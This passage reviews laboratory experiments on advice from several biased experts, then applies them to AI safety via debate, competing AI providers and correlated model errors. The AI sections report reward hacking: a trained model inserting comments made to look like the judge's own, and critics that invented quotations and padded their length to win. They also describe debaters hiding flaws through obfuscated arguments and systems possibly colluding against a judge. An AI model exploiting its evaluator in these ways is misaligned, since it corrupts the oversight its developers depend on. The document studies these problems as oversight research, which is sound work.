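The experts came closer to the theory. In the unrotated treatment, they exaggerated by about 50° on the circle where their bias was 60° and by less than 1° on average on the other circle. Exaggerating along one's own bias does no harm in this equilibrium because it doesn't change the quantity the decision-maker is supposed to use.

Experts' reports became less precise as Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases. In the unrotated treatment, 82% of exaggerations were within 10° of the direction of the expert's bias, compared with 59% in the partly rotated treatment and 49% in the fully rotated one. In the fully rotated treatment, experts also exaggerated more on the circle where they opposed each other (about 62°) than on the circle where they agreed (53°), although their bias was 45° on both. This makes sense if they expected decision-makers to average opposing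 reports.

Vespa and Wilson also calculate how well a decision-maker could have done with the reports she actually received:

| Decision rule | Partly rotated | Fully rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Combine both circles, as in equilibrium | 81% | 72% |
| Best simple rule for each circle separately | 75% | 59% |
| What participants achieved | 56% | 39% |

In the fully rotated treatment, imprecise reports thus accounted for 28 percentage points of the loss. Ignoring the connection between the circles accounted for another 13, and using the reports badly within each circle accounted for 20. Decision-makers were responsible for slightly more than half of the total loss, as Vespa and Wilson conclude, but ignoring the connection was the smallest of the three parts.

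The circles probably caused some of the remaining loss. Any two points on a circle have two arcs between them, and in 28% of the fully rotated data the decision-maker chose a point on the wrong arc. But the neglected connection may have caused a loss of more than 13 points, because experts who expect averaging have a reason to distort their reports further.

### When reports can contradict each other

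Every pair of reports in Vespa and Wilson's experiment described a possible state. Lai and colleagues studied what happens when some pairs do not. Their game has two issues with two possible values each, which makes four states. Each expert shares the decision-maker's interests on one issue, although their interests conflict overall.

The state has two parts: left or right on one issue, and up or down on the other. In equilibrium, one expert truthfully says left or right, and the other truthfully says up or down. With only one expert, the decision-maker learns only part of the state. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an early draft by Lai, Lim and Wang (2011), reported that decision-makers identified the state significantly more often with two experts than with one.

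In a later draft with the same title, Lai, Lim and Wang (2014) found that participants followed the equilibrium when each expert agreed with the decision-maker on one part of the best action, but followed it less closely when this agreement was missing in some states. This resembles the result on the circles, where decision-makers also did best when each expert was unbiased about one issue.

Lai and colleagues changed the available states and messages in the main treatments of the final version so that some pairs of reports implied an impossible state. Vespa and Wilson report that experts then revealed significantly less information.

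After such a pair of reports, the decision-maker knows that someone lied but not who, as in Ambrus and Takahashi's budget example. Whether the experts are honest depends on how they expect her to respond, and participants in an experiment have no obvious way to agree on what her response will be.

The range of permitted messages matters for the same reason. The experts' reports cannot overlap if each expert can speak about only one issue, but experts who can each name a whole state can contradict each other, even when all four states are possible. Vespa and Wilson read Lai and colleagues' results as evidence that restricting messages can increase the information experts convey.

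### Two experts on a single issue

In a paper published online in December 2018, Battaglini and colleagues tested the informational theory of legislative committees. Two committee members with opposing biases advised a legislature under either the open or the closed rule.

The members gave useful information under both rules, and the legislature made better decisions because of it. Two further predictions of Gilligan and Krehbiel's model also held:

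- More biased members conveyed less information, which is the outlier principle.
- The open rule was more distributionally efficient, meaning that policy favoured the committee less at the legislature's expense.

The model also predicts that a closed rule draws out more information. When the biases were less extreme, the open rule's distributional advantage outweighed this informational advantage. This agrees with Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria, in which the legislature does better under the open rule when biases are below 1/8.

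The result on outliers also bears on Krehbiel's dispute with Krishna and Morgan. In Krishna and Morgan's open-rule equilibrium, more extreme members do no harm if their biases are within the limit for full revelation, but in the laboratory they did. This is evidence against their equilibrium as a description of behaviour. It doesn't show that participants played Gilligan and Krehbiel's, because larger biases could also lead to worse decisions if decision-makers average exaggerated and somewhat erratic reports.

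Battaglini and colleagues' experiment gives less support to the idea that a legislature should consult a second, opposing member. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, adding this member greatly reduces the legislature's loss under the open rule. But in reviewing this literature, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024, *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*) report that decision-makers in the experiment were no better informed with the additional expert. Lone experts revealed more than theory predicts, while pairs did not reveal everything.

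William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon ran several experiments with competing experts on a single issue, including a 2019 study in which the experts spoke in turn. Albertazzi and colleagues report the same pattern as in the committee experiment: one expert over-communicated, two experts revealed their information incompletely, and the decision did not improve. Krishna and Morgan's self-serving test would have allowed almost full revelation in such a setting if the experts had small opposing biases, but it requires the decision-maker to apply an exact cut-off to the second expert's objections.

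Minozzi and Woon's 2016 experiment is an exception. Two experts reported at the same time, and each privately knew his own preferences. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the outcome as over-communication that came close to full revelation. This is surprising, because a decision-maker who doesn't know the biases should find it harder to correct for them. The two studies differ in both speaking order and what the decision-maker knows about the experts, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

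Whether experts report simultaneously or in sequence may matter little by itself. Bayindir and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 2020 and found no statistically significant over-communication by two experts in either case. Taken with the other studies, this suggests that the extra honesty seen with one expert often weakens when a rival is present. Participants may feel less obliged to be honest when someone else is also advising the decision-maker, or they may exaggerate to offset the distortion they expect from their rival.

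### When lying costs money

Albertazzi and colleagues recruited 192 students at the University of Trento in 2021 and compared having one active expert with having two. Experts had to pay to lie, so the experiment was not pure cheap talk.

The state was a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero. The decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative, and earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. One expert always wanted her to say "positive" and the other always wanted "negative". Each earned 800 points more if she guessed what he wanted, but lost 25/3 points for each unit by which he misreported the state. Without a penalty for lying, neither expert could have told her anything in equilibrium, because the guess each wanted didn't depend on the state.

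The cost of lying makes full revelation possible even with one expert. A lie of 96 units costs the expert 800 points, which is all he gains by persuading the decision maker that the number is positive. She can therefore refuse to say "positive" unless he reports at least 96. If the number is negative, he would have to lie by more than 96 units, which would cost more than he could gain. But he has to exaggerate even when the number is positive but below 96. If it is 20, he must still report 96 to be believed, which costs him about 633 points.

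With two experts, there is a fully revealing equilibrium in which she applies this test to only one of them. She makes mistakes in other equilibria, whether she consults one expert or two, so the theory doesn't predict whether a second expert will help.

| | One active expert | Two active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the most informative equilibrium | 0% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a less informative equilibrium | 47% | 38% |
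| Mistakes in the experiment | 28% | 26% |
| Truthful reports in the experiment | 57% | 49% |

Competition did not make decision-makers significantly better informed. The average expert spent about the same amount on lying whether or not they had a rival, so two experts together spent about twice as much as one. Each also persuaded the decision-maker less often. Total earnings were therefore significantly lower with two experts, and the experts bore the loss.

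When the two reports agreed on the sign, decision-makers followed them at least 98% of the time. When the first expert reported a positive number and the second a negative one, decision-makers chose "negative" 51% of the time. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that decision-makers disregarded conflicting reports. The 51% figure alone can't establish this, because the experts' situations mirror each other, so a decision-maker who always sided with the larger claim would also choose "negative" about half the time.

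The experts reported privately and at the same time, so the results do not test Vaccari's argument for hearing opposed experts in public, one after the other. Albertazzi and colleagues had planned a treatment with sequential reports but lacked the money to run it.

Competition also reduced welfare in a 2023 experiment by Agranov and colleagues. Sellers who bore a cost for lying described their own products to buyers. With competition, sellers lied more often and buyers believed them more readily, leaving everyone worse off. But each seller had information about a different product, so buyers could not check one seller's report against another's.

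Results were better when experts could hide evidence but not lie. Albertazzi and colleagues report that in Sheth's 2021 experiment, competition led experts to disclose significantly more and left decision-makers better off, though they still did not disclose everything. When experts can't lie, the decision-maker never has to decide which of two conflicting reports is false.

### Where a second expert helped

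The experiments suggest that a second expert is most useful when the decision-maker can take that expert's report at face value. This is possible in Lai and colleagues' basic game, where each expert supplies a different part of the answer, and in disclosure experiments, where everything the experts show is true. A second expert helped much less when the decision-maker had to compare conflicting reports and work out who had lied.

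This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many ways. Vespa and Wilson's experiment supports it best, because it changed only the direction of the biases. But its three main treatments all had two experts, so they measure how close decision-makers came to full revelation, not how much the second expert added.

Decision-makers' mistakes explain only part of these results. On the circles, they lost more than the experts did, mostly because they used the reports poorly. In the Trento experiment, about half the reports were false, and decision-makers sometimes trusted them too much and sometimes too little. On a single issue, the effect of adding a second expert was disappointing partly because the first was more honest than expected.

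Vespa and Wilson suggest that in the fully rotated treatment, the decision-maker could ask expert 1 only for the sum of the two angles and expert 2 only for the difference. Each expert is unbiased about the question he answers, so she would not have to work out how far either has exaggerated. Lai and colleagues' findings on restricted messages make it more plausible that this would help, but Vespa and Wilson did not test it.

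The idea is also easiest to apply when the biases are at right angles, as they were in all three treatments. In the earlier example with roads and flood defences, each expert is biased on the question he answers and is honest only because he understands how the other's answer limits him. Vespa and Wilson acknowledge that experts might exaggerate differently when their biases are not at right angles.

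### Practice, money and students

Participants in these experiments had many chances to learn. In Vespa and Wilson's main treatments, everyone played five rounds in each role, with the true state revealed after every round, and then made five more decisions using earlier reports. By then they had spent ten rounds as experts and had felt the temptation to exaggerate. In another version of the fully rotated treatment, they made fifteen of these final decisions, and the results were not substantially different.

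That extra practice involved recorded reports, so it can't show how experts would adapt to what decision-makers do. In the rotated treatments, experts could have gained by exaggerating more, so communication might get worse with longer play as they discover this. In the unrotated treatment, most participants' strategies were already best responses to one another, so the good result is more likely to last.

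The payments were modest, but mistakes still cost decision-makers a meaningful amount. Vespa and Wilson paid for two randomly chosen rounds, for a total of $10 to $40. In the fully rotated treatment, decision-makers earned over $10 less per paid round than they would have under full revelation. Albertazzi and colleagues paid an average of €11.93 for a session of about 80 minutes. Higher stakes might make decision-makers more careful but could also make experts more willing to lie, so they would not necessarily improve the decisions.

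Both experiments used students. Legislators and managers have more experience with biased advice and have staff who could work out what two reports jointly imply. However, the students learned after every round what the right decision would have been, while legislators and managers rarely find out so soon. Legislators and managers also often deal with the same advisers for years. Albertazzi and colleagues formed new anonymous groups every round, so decision-makers could not tell which experts had been caught lying in earlier rounds.

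## Debate between AI systems compared with cheap talk, 2018–2026

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers that people rate highly. This fails when the raters cannot tell which answers are right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system attack the first one's answer:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
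2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Once the systems are trained, users can take an answer without running a debate. In the proposal, the two systems may give the same answer, but experiments usually assign them opposite ones. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

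### Four differences from cheap talk

The debaters take the place of the experts, and the judge takes the place of the decision-maker.

Training rewards debaters for winning, regardless of what anyone then does with the answer, which makes the truth harder to obtain. In cheap talk, an expert with a bias of 1/12 admits that the state is low because a false "high" would move the action too far even for that expert. A debater assigned to argue for "yes" always gains from a "yes", much like the extreme experts in Krishna and Morgan's model, who reveal nothing to the decision-maker. It helps the judge that the designer chooses the reward, because the judge then knows which way each debater is biased, unless training has given the debater other aims.

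The debaters' interests are also exactly opposed, so no joint lie can benefit both. This helps the judge but rules out the lower-report rule, which needs experts biased in the same direction. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might still work together to deceive the judge. They could have a reason to if they cared about anything beyond winning the debate.

Unlike the decision-maker in cheap talk, the judge in a debate can check some of what the debaters say, which makes the truth easier to obtain. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, also a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them, so the experiment is closer to verifiable disclosure than to cheap talk. The judge identified 59.4% of digits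 from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

Finally, the designer fixes the reward rule before training, and can therefore commit to punishments that a cheap-talk decision-maker would not carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debate as a game in which one debater's payoff is the probability that the rule accepts its answer, and the other's is the probability that the rule rejects it. Commitment helps if the judge applies the rule well, but if she makes predictable mistakes, training can teach the debaters to exploit them.

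Making the debaters commit to an answer can also help. In the digit experiment, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance.

### A yes/no question

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. One debater always argues for yes and the other for no. Both know the answer, but the judge does not, and she cannot check anything they say.

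To see whether the debate could still inform the judge, suppose she said "yes" 80% of the time when the answer was yes and 40% of the time when it was no. In a mixed debate, the yes-debater would talk as it does when the answer is yes, and the no-debater as it does when the answer is no.

- When the answer is yes, the no-debater can bring about the mixed debate by changing what it says. In equilibrium it must not gain from this, so the mixed debate must lead to "yes" at least 80% of the time.
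- When the answer is no, the yes-debater can bring about the same debate. It must not gain either, so the mixed debate must lead to "yes" at most 40% of the time.

The two cannot both be true. The same argument rules out any other difference between the two percentages, so the judge says "yes" equally often whatever the correct answer is, and she is right half the time. The argument holds however she reaches her verdict, so committing to a rule in advance does not help her.

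If the debaters can choose their answers, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and the judge tosses a coin to pick the winner. But a liar would also win half the time, so neither debater has a positive reason to be honest.

Now suppose the yes-debater must set out its case in ten steps. If the answer is yes, all ten are true. If the answer is no, exactly one is false, and the no-debater knows which. The judge can check one step. If she picks it at random and says "no" only when it fails, she is right 55% of the time. If she lets the no-debater pick the step, she is always right. When the answer is yes, the no-debater can still claim it is no, but the step it names will pass the check.

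The result depends on the no-debater being able to find the false step and on the judge checking steps reliably. If the no-debater finds the false step with probability f, the judge is right with probability (1 + f)/2. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true steps. If she picks a step at random, she rejects a sound case 5% of the time. But if the no-debater can predict her mistakes, it can defeat any sound case that contains a step she would misjudge, which is about 40% of sound cases.

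Irving and colleagues show how repeated challenges could settle questions too large for the judge to examine. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes its claim about the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong. Its opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

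In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could use this method to settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the transcript she must inspect and concludes that complex tasks may need very little human judgment.

### Flaws that neither side can find

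Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* how a dishonest debater can exploit this. They say that work by Barnes in 2020 identified this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, and that such arguments also arose in practice in that work.

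Suppose two AI systems debate whether a very large number is prime. A quick test can show that it is not, but there is no known quick way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that this is false for at least one range, but cannot say which without finding a factor. If only one range contains a factor, the opponent has a one in ten chance of guessing it. After three rounds of splitting, the chance of guessing correctly every time is one in a thousand.

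Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by asking the opponent for probabilities instead of the location of the flaw. In their protocol, one system is the prover and the other is the estimator:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

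Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability with its new ones, and the last round compares its probability with human judgment. The prover gains if it correctly identified whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and gains more if the error is large.

In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range that has none. The estimator's probability is then off by only 0.1, and by 0.01 after another such split, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

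Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims have only small effects on the conclusion. Second, for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to the amount warranted by its correct answers. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, provided each claim splits into a few smaller ones.

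The prover therefore answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the right equilibrium. The proof assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and the guarantee holds on average, not for every question. The protocol also rejects true claims supported only by unstable arguments. A version dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

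*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a debater claims that most papers on a topic support some conclusion, and counts two thirds of them as support. If no more than half actually support it, the debater must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers it counted. Its opponent does not need to know which ones, because picking one of the counted papers at random will find an error at least a quarter of the time.

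If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single error could overturn the claim. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too fragile. This rule relies on the designer's power to commit to it, since the debater loses even if the judge believes that all 50 papers support the conclusion.

With three levels of such claims, one debate exposes a false answer at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. If every claim rested on 99 smaller ones, checking them all would require about 970,000 judgments. Honesty is each debater's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions.

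### Experiments with human judges

These proofs assume a reliable judge, but human judges make mistakes. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known developments in science and technology. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, taking three turns each. Judges answered before and after reading a debate, and about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser arguing for either the right or the wrong answer. Several AI models also judged the debates.

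| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The human result is encouraging but modest. The people who read debates started ten points below those who questioned a single adviser, so part of their gain may be regression to the mean. They also finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues got the best human results by combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges confer after the debate did not help.

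Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case to win over the judge. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect.

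### AI judges and training

Earlier experiments with AI judges gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the judge could not see the evidence, while a study led by Kenton the same year found little or no benefit when the judge could see it.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason using programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with hearing only the proposer for five pairs of models. Debate improved the score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

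Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The ten-step example also depends on an opponent that finds the flaw and a judge who checks it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser as ways to help AI models judge claims about Covid and climate. A correct adviser raised the judges' accuracy more than debate did, but an incorrect one lowered it sharply, so debate was safer.

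Most of these experiments used debaters with no training in debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, including by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

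The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at length. It won almost every debate in early trials until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They expect debate training to produce this kind of exploitation by default, and acknowledge that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Instructions to be honest made no difference. The critic learned to object to correct solutions even when the prompt told it to confirm them, because it gained only when the judge rejected a solution.

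When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking. Allowing a rebuttal restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge, although the rebuttals relied on capital letters and on accusing the critic.

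## Checking AI advisors against one another, 2025–2026

A person who doubts one AI system's advice can easily ask another. In a debate, the developer rewards two systems for defeating each other, but the systems people consult in practice have whatever aims their makers gave them. The second system may therefore have a different bias, the same bias or one the user knows nothing about.

### Providers who compete for influence

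*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who can consult several AI systems, none of which fully shares her aims. Its main example is a doctor choosing a treatment. Each system aims to help the patient recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors a system, the favouritism cancels out, and the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

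The user is the decision-maker, and the providers of the AI systems take the place of the experts. The game runs as follows:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation policy, which fixes how its system will answer anything the user says, given what the system knows.
2. The user sees all the policies and decides how to question the systems.
3. The systems learn their information, which is the same for all of them. She talks to each one privately and then acts.

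Providers care about what she does, whichever system persuaded her to do it. The main assumption is that some weighted average of their payoffs comes close to hers. If u is her payoff from action y in state θ and Uᵢ is provider i's, there must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

| w₁U₁(y, θ) + … + wₖUₖ(y, θ) + c − u(y, θ) | ≤ ε

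All such weighted averages form the convex hull of the providers' payoffs, and ε measures how far her payoff is from that hull, ignoring the constant.

An example from the paper's appendix shows why this helps. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. Her payoff is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if she convicts an innocent one and 0 if she acquits. The defence lawyer gets 2 if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if she acquits a guilty one and 0 if she convicts. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's payoffs always add up to the judge's.

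Suppose first that each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer commits to calling every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she breaks the tie by acquitting. She is right two thirds of the time, the same as if she convicted everyone.

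Now suppose each lawyer takes the other's policy into account. Either could commit to telling the whole truth, and the judge would then always be right. The prosecutor would get 4/3 and the defence lawyer 2/3. In equilibrium neither gains by switching to the truth, so the prosecutor must be getting at least 4/3 and the defence lawyer at least 2/3. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so it is at least 2, which means she is always right.

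The paper's first theorem generalises this argument. If a perfectly aligned system could teach the user which action is best, in every equilibrium she gets within 2ε of what that system would give her.

### Why this is not cheap talk

In cheap talk, the judge would learn nothing from these two lawyers. One always wants a conviction and the other an acquittal, so the argument that ruled out informative debate without checking applies to them too. Here, however, the lawyers commit to their policies before they learn the facts, and the judge can see those policies.

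Commitment also removes the babbling equilibrium, because a provider that prefers full disclosure to silence can adopt an honest policy that the user will see and respond to. In cheap talk, an expert who privately decided to be honest could not make the decision-maker believe it.

Collina and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that providers fix a model's parameters before release, and that changing them takes time and money. They add that cheap talk may become the better framework as AI agents carry more memory between sessions and adapt to their users. Even with a fixed model, the user has to infer its policy from its past answers, so she may miss a bias that affects only rare questions.

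### Opposite biases cancel out

The condition is easy to check with squared losses. The user's payoff is −(y − θ)², and a provider with bias bᵢ gets

−(y − θ − bᵢ)² = −(y − θ)² + 2bᵢ(y − θ) − bᵢ²

In a weighted average of such payoffs, the first term is the user's own payoff and the last is a constant. The middle term disappears if the weighted average of the biases is zero. With biases b and −b, equal weights give the user's payoff minus b². The definition allows a constant, so c = b² makes the match exact. Biases of different sizes can also work, such as 0.1 and −0.3 with weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

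No weighted average of two biases with the same sign is zero. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the closest match puts all the weight on the first provider, and ε is then 0.05 on a range of states from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees only that the user's expected loss is at most 0.1, which doesn't help because her expected loss without any advice is just 0.083.

With squared losses, however, she doesn't need the guarantee, because even a single provider that can commit does best by revealing everything. Competition matters for payoffs like the lawyers', because if the defence lawyer were the only source, he would gain by withholding some information from the judge.

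When a decision covers several issues, each bias is a vector, and the weighted average of the vectors must be zero. This is very different from Battaglini's requirement that two experts' biases not be parallel:

| Biases on two issues | Average to zero? | Not parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | No | Yes |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | Yes | No |
| (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1) | Yes | Yes, for every pair |

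Two biased experts can never meet both requirements, because their biases average to zero only if they point in exactly opposite directions. Battaglini's decision-maker asks each expert about something the other would distort, so she must know the biases, and they can't lie along the same line. In the competition model, the user needs to know the policies, but not the biases or the weights, which appear only in the proof.

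The condition fails whenever there is some direction in which every provider wants to push the decision. For example, if all AI companies wanted people to use chatbots more, consulting another company's chatbot would not help a user decide how much to rely on chatbots.

When the condition holds exactly, it also protects a single user from deals among the providers. Any joint change of policy that hurts her lowers the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider is worse off.

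### Users who can't do everything the theorem asks

The first theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned system could show the user exactly which action is best. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways.

In one version, the user evaluates all the systems and then relies only on the one that serves her best. In every equilibrium, she still gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her, even if no system could tell her everything relevant. Providers she doesn't choose still care about what she does, so if she were doing badly, at least one of them would gain by offering her a better system.

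In the other version, she talks to all the systems but follows simple rules. In each round, she honestly states how good she expects each action to be. She then chooses an action at random, favoring those that look better, so small errors in her estimates change her behavior only slightly. The result also requires her own information to matter less once she has the systems' information.

This second guarantee is far from practical. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and there are ten possible actions, the paper's formulas require about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure with 95% probability that all her estimates are within 0.1 of the correct values. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might need far fewer.

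### Do real systems' biases cancel out?

Biases could cancel out by chance if every provider tried to match the user's aims and erred in its own way. Collina and colleagues derive how many providers would be enough if the errors were independent and averaged zero. With ten actions and ten states, 415 providers would reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough if the weights suit the user. But if all the providers err in the same direction, adding more does not remove the error they share.

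Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages come closer to a user's aims than any single system does. In one test, a language model's ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios stood in for the user's aims. They then created 100 imperfect versions of the model by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. When the target was the average rating people gave to films, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did worse on films than the best single version, so the choice of weights matters.

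A third test compared the answers of nine language models with those of individual Americans in opinion polls. Weighted combinations of the models' answers again came closer to the Americans' answers than the best single model did.

These results give the condition only limited support. In the ethics test, gpt-4.1-mini produced both the user's ratings and all the imperfect versions. Rewording a prompt is also a poor substitute for a company's commercial interests. Finally, the tests measure average error, while ε is the largest error for any action in any state.

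Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to five or six providers, in which the user picks one system. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider improved the user's outcome significantly.

### Many users and one model

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different aims, each of whom again picks one system. The main question is whether a provider can give each user a different policy, as a chatbot with a memory of its users might, or must offer everyone the same one, as with a model that anyone can download.

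One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has ten equally likely states and two users. Each user gets 1 for guessing the state correctly, 0 for a wrong guess and 0.2 for not guessing. Provider A gets 1/4 if user 1 guesses correctly and 3/4 if user 2 doesn't guess. Provider B has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

If both providers must treat the users alike, there is an equilibrium in which neither reveals anything. An uninformed guess is worth only 0.1, so neither user guesses, and each provider gets 3/4. If provider A revealed the state, both users would guess correctly and A would get only 1/4.

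With personalised policies, the providers no longer both stay silent. Provider A gains by telling user 1 the state while staying silent towards user 2, and provider B gains by doing the reverse. Both users then learn the state and each gets 1 instead of 0.2, while each provider gets 1/4. Both providers would be better off if they could agree to stay silent, so the protection a single user has against such deals does not extend to several users.

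More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that each provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. With personalised policies, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system that knew only what all the providers know. Adding a new user doesn't weaken this guarantee for the others.

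If everyone gets the same policy, the guarantee requires each provider's payoff to be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. It also requires either that one policy is best for all users, such as full disclosure, or that losing one round of conversation lowers their payoffs only slightly. Adding a user can break the guarantee. In the paper's example, a provider wants the new user to stay uninformed, so it stops informing anyone, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

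In the polling data, demographic groups served as the users and language models as the providers. The stricter condition fitted less well, with errors 30–40% larger. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. The language models were not competing for these groups, so the data test the assumptions about preferences but not the predicted behaviour.

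Personalisation helps in this model because users see the policies that apply to them and choose the best one. A user who could not tell how a system had adapted to her would lose that protection.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even unbiased systems are poor checks on one another if they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

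Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in separate work in 2025, using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

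A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly:

| Assumption about errors | How often the models agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 98% |
| Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 66% | 96% |
| As above, and each model is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong | 76% | 92% |

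If the models' errors are independent, agreement raises the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 48:1. In the last row, the odds reach only about 12:1, even though the models agree more often. Disagreement is more reliable evidence, because if two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong.

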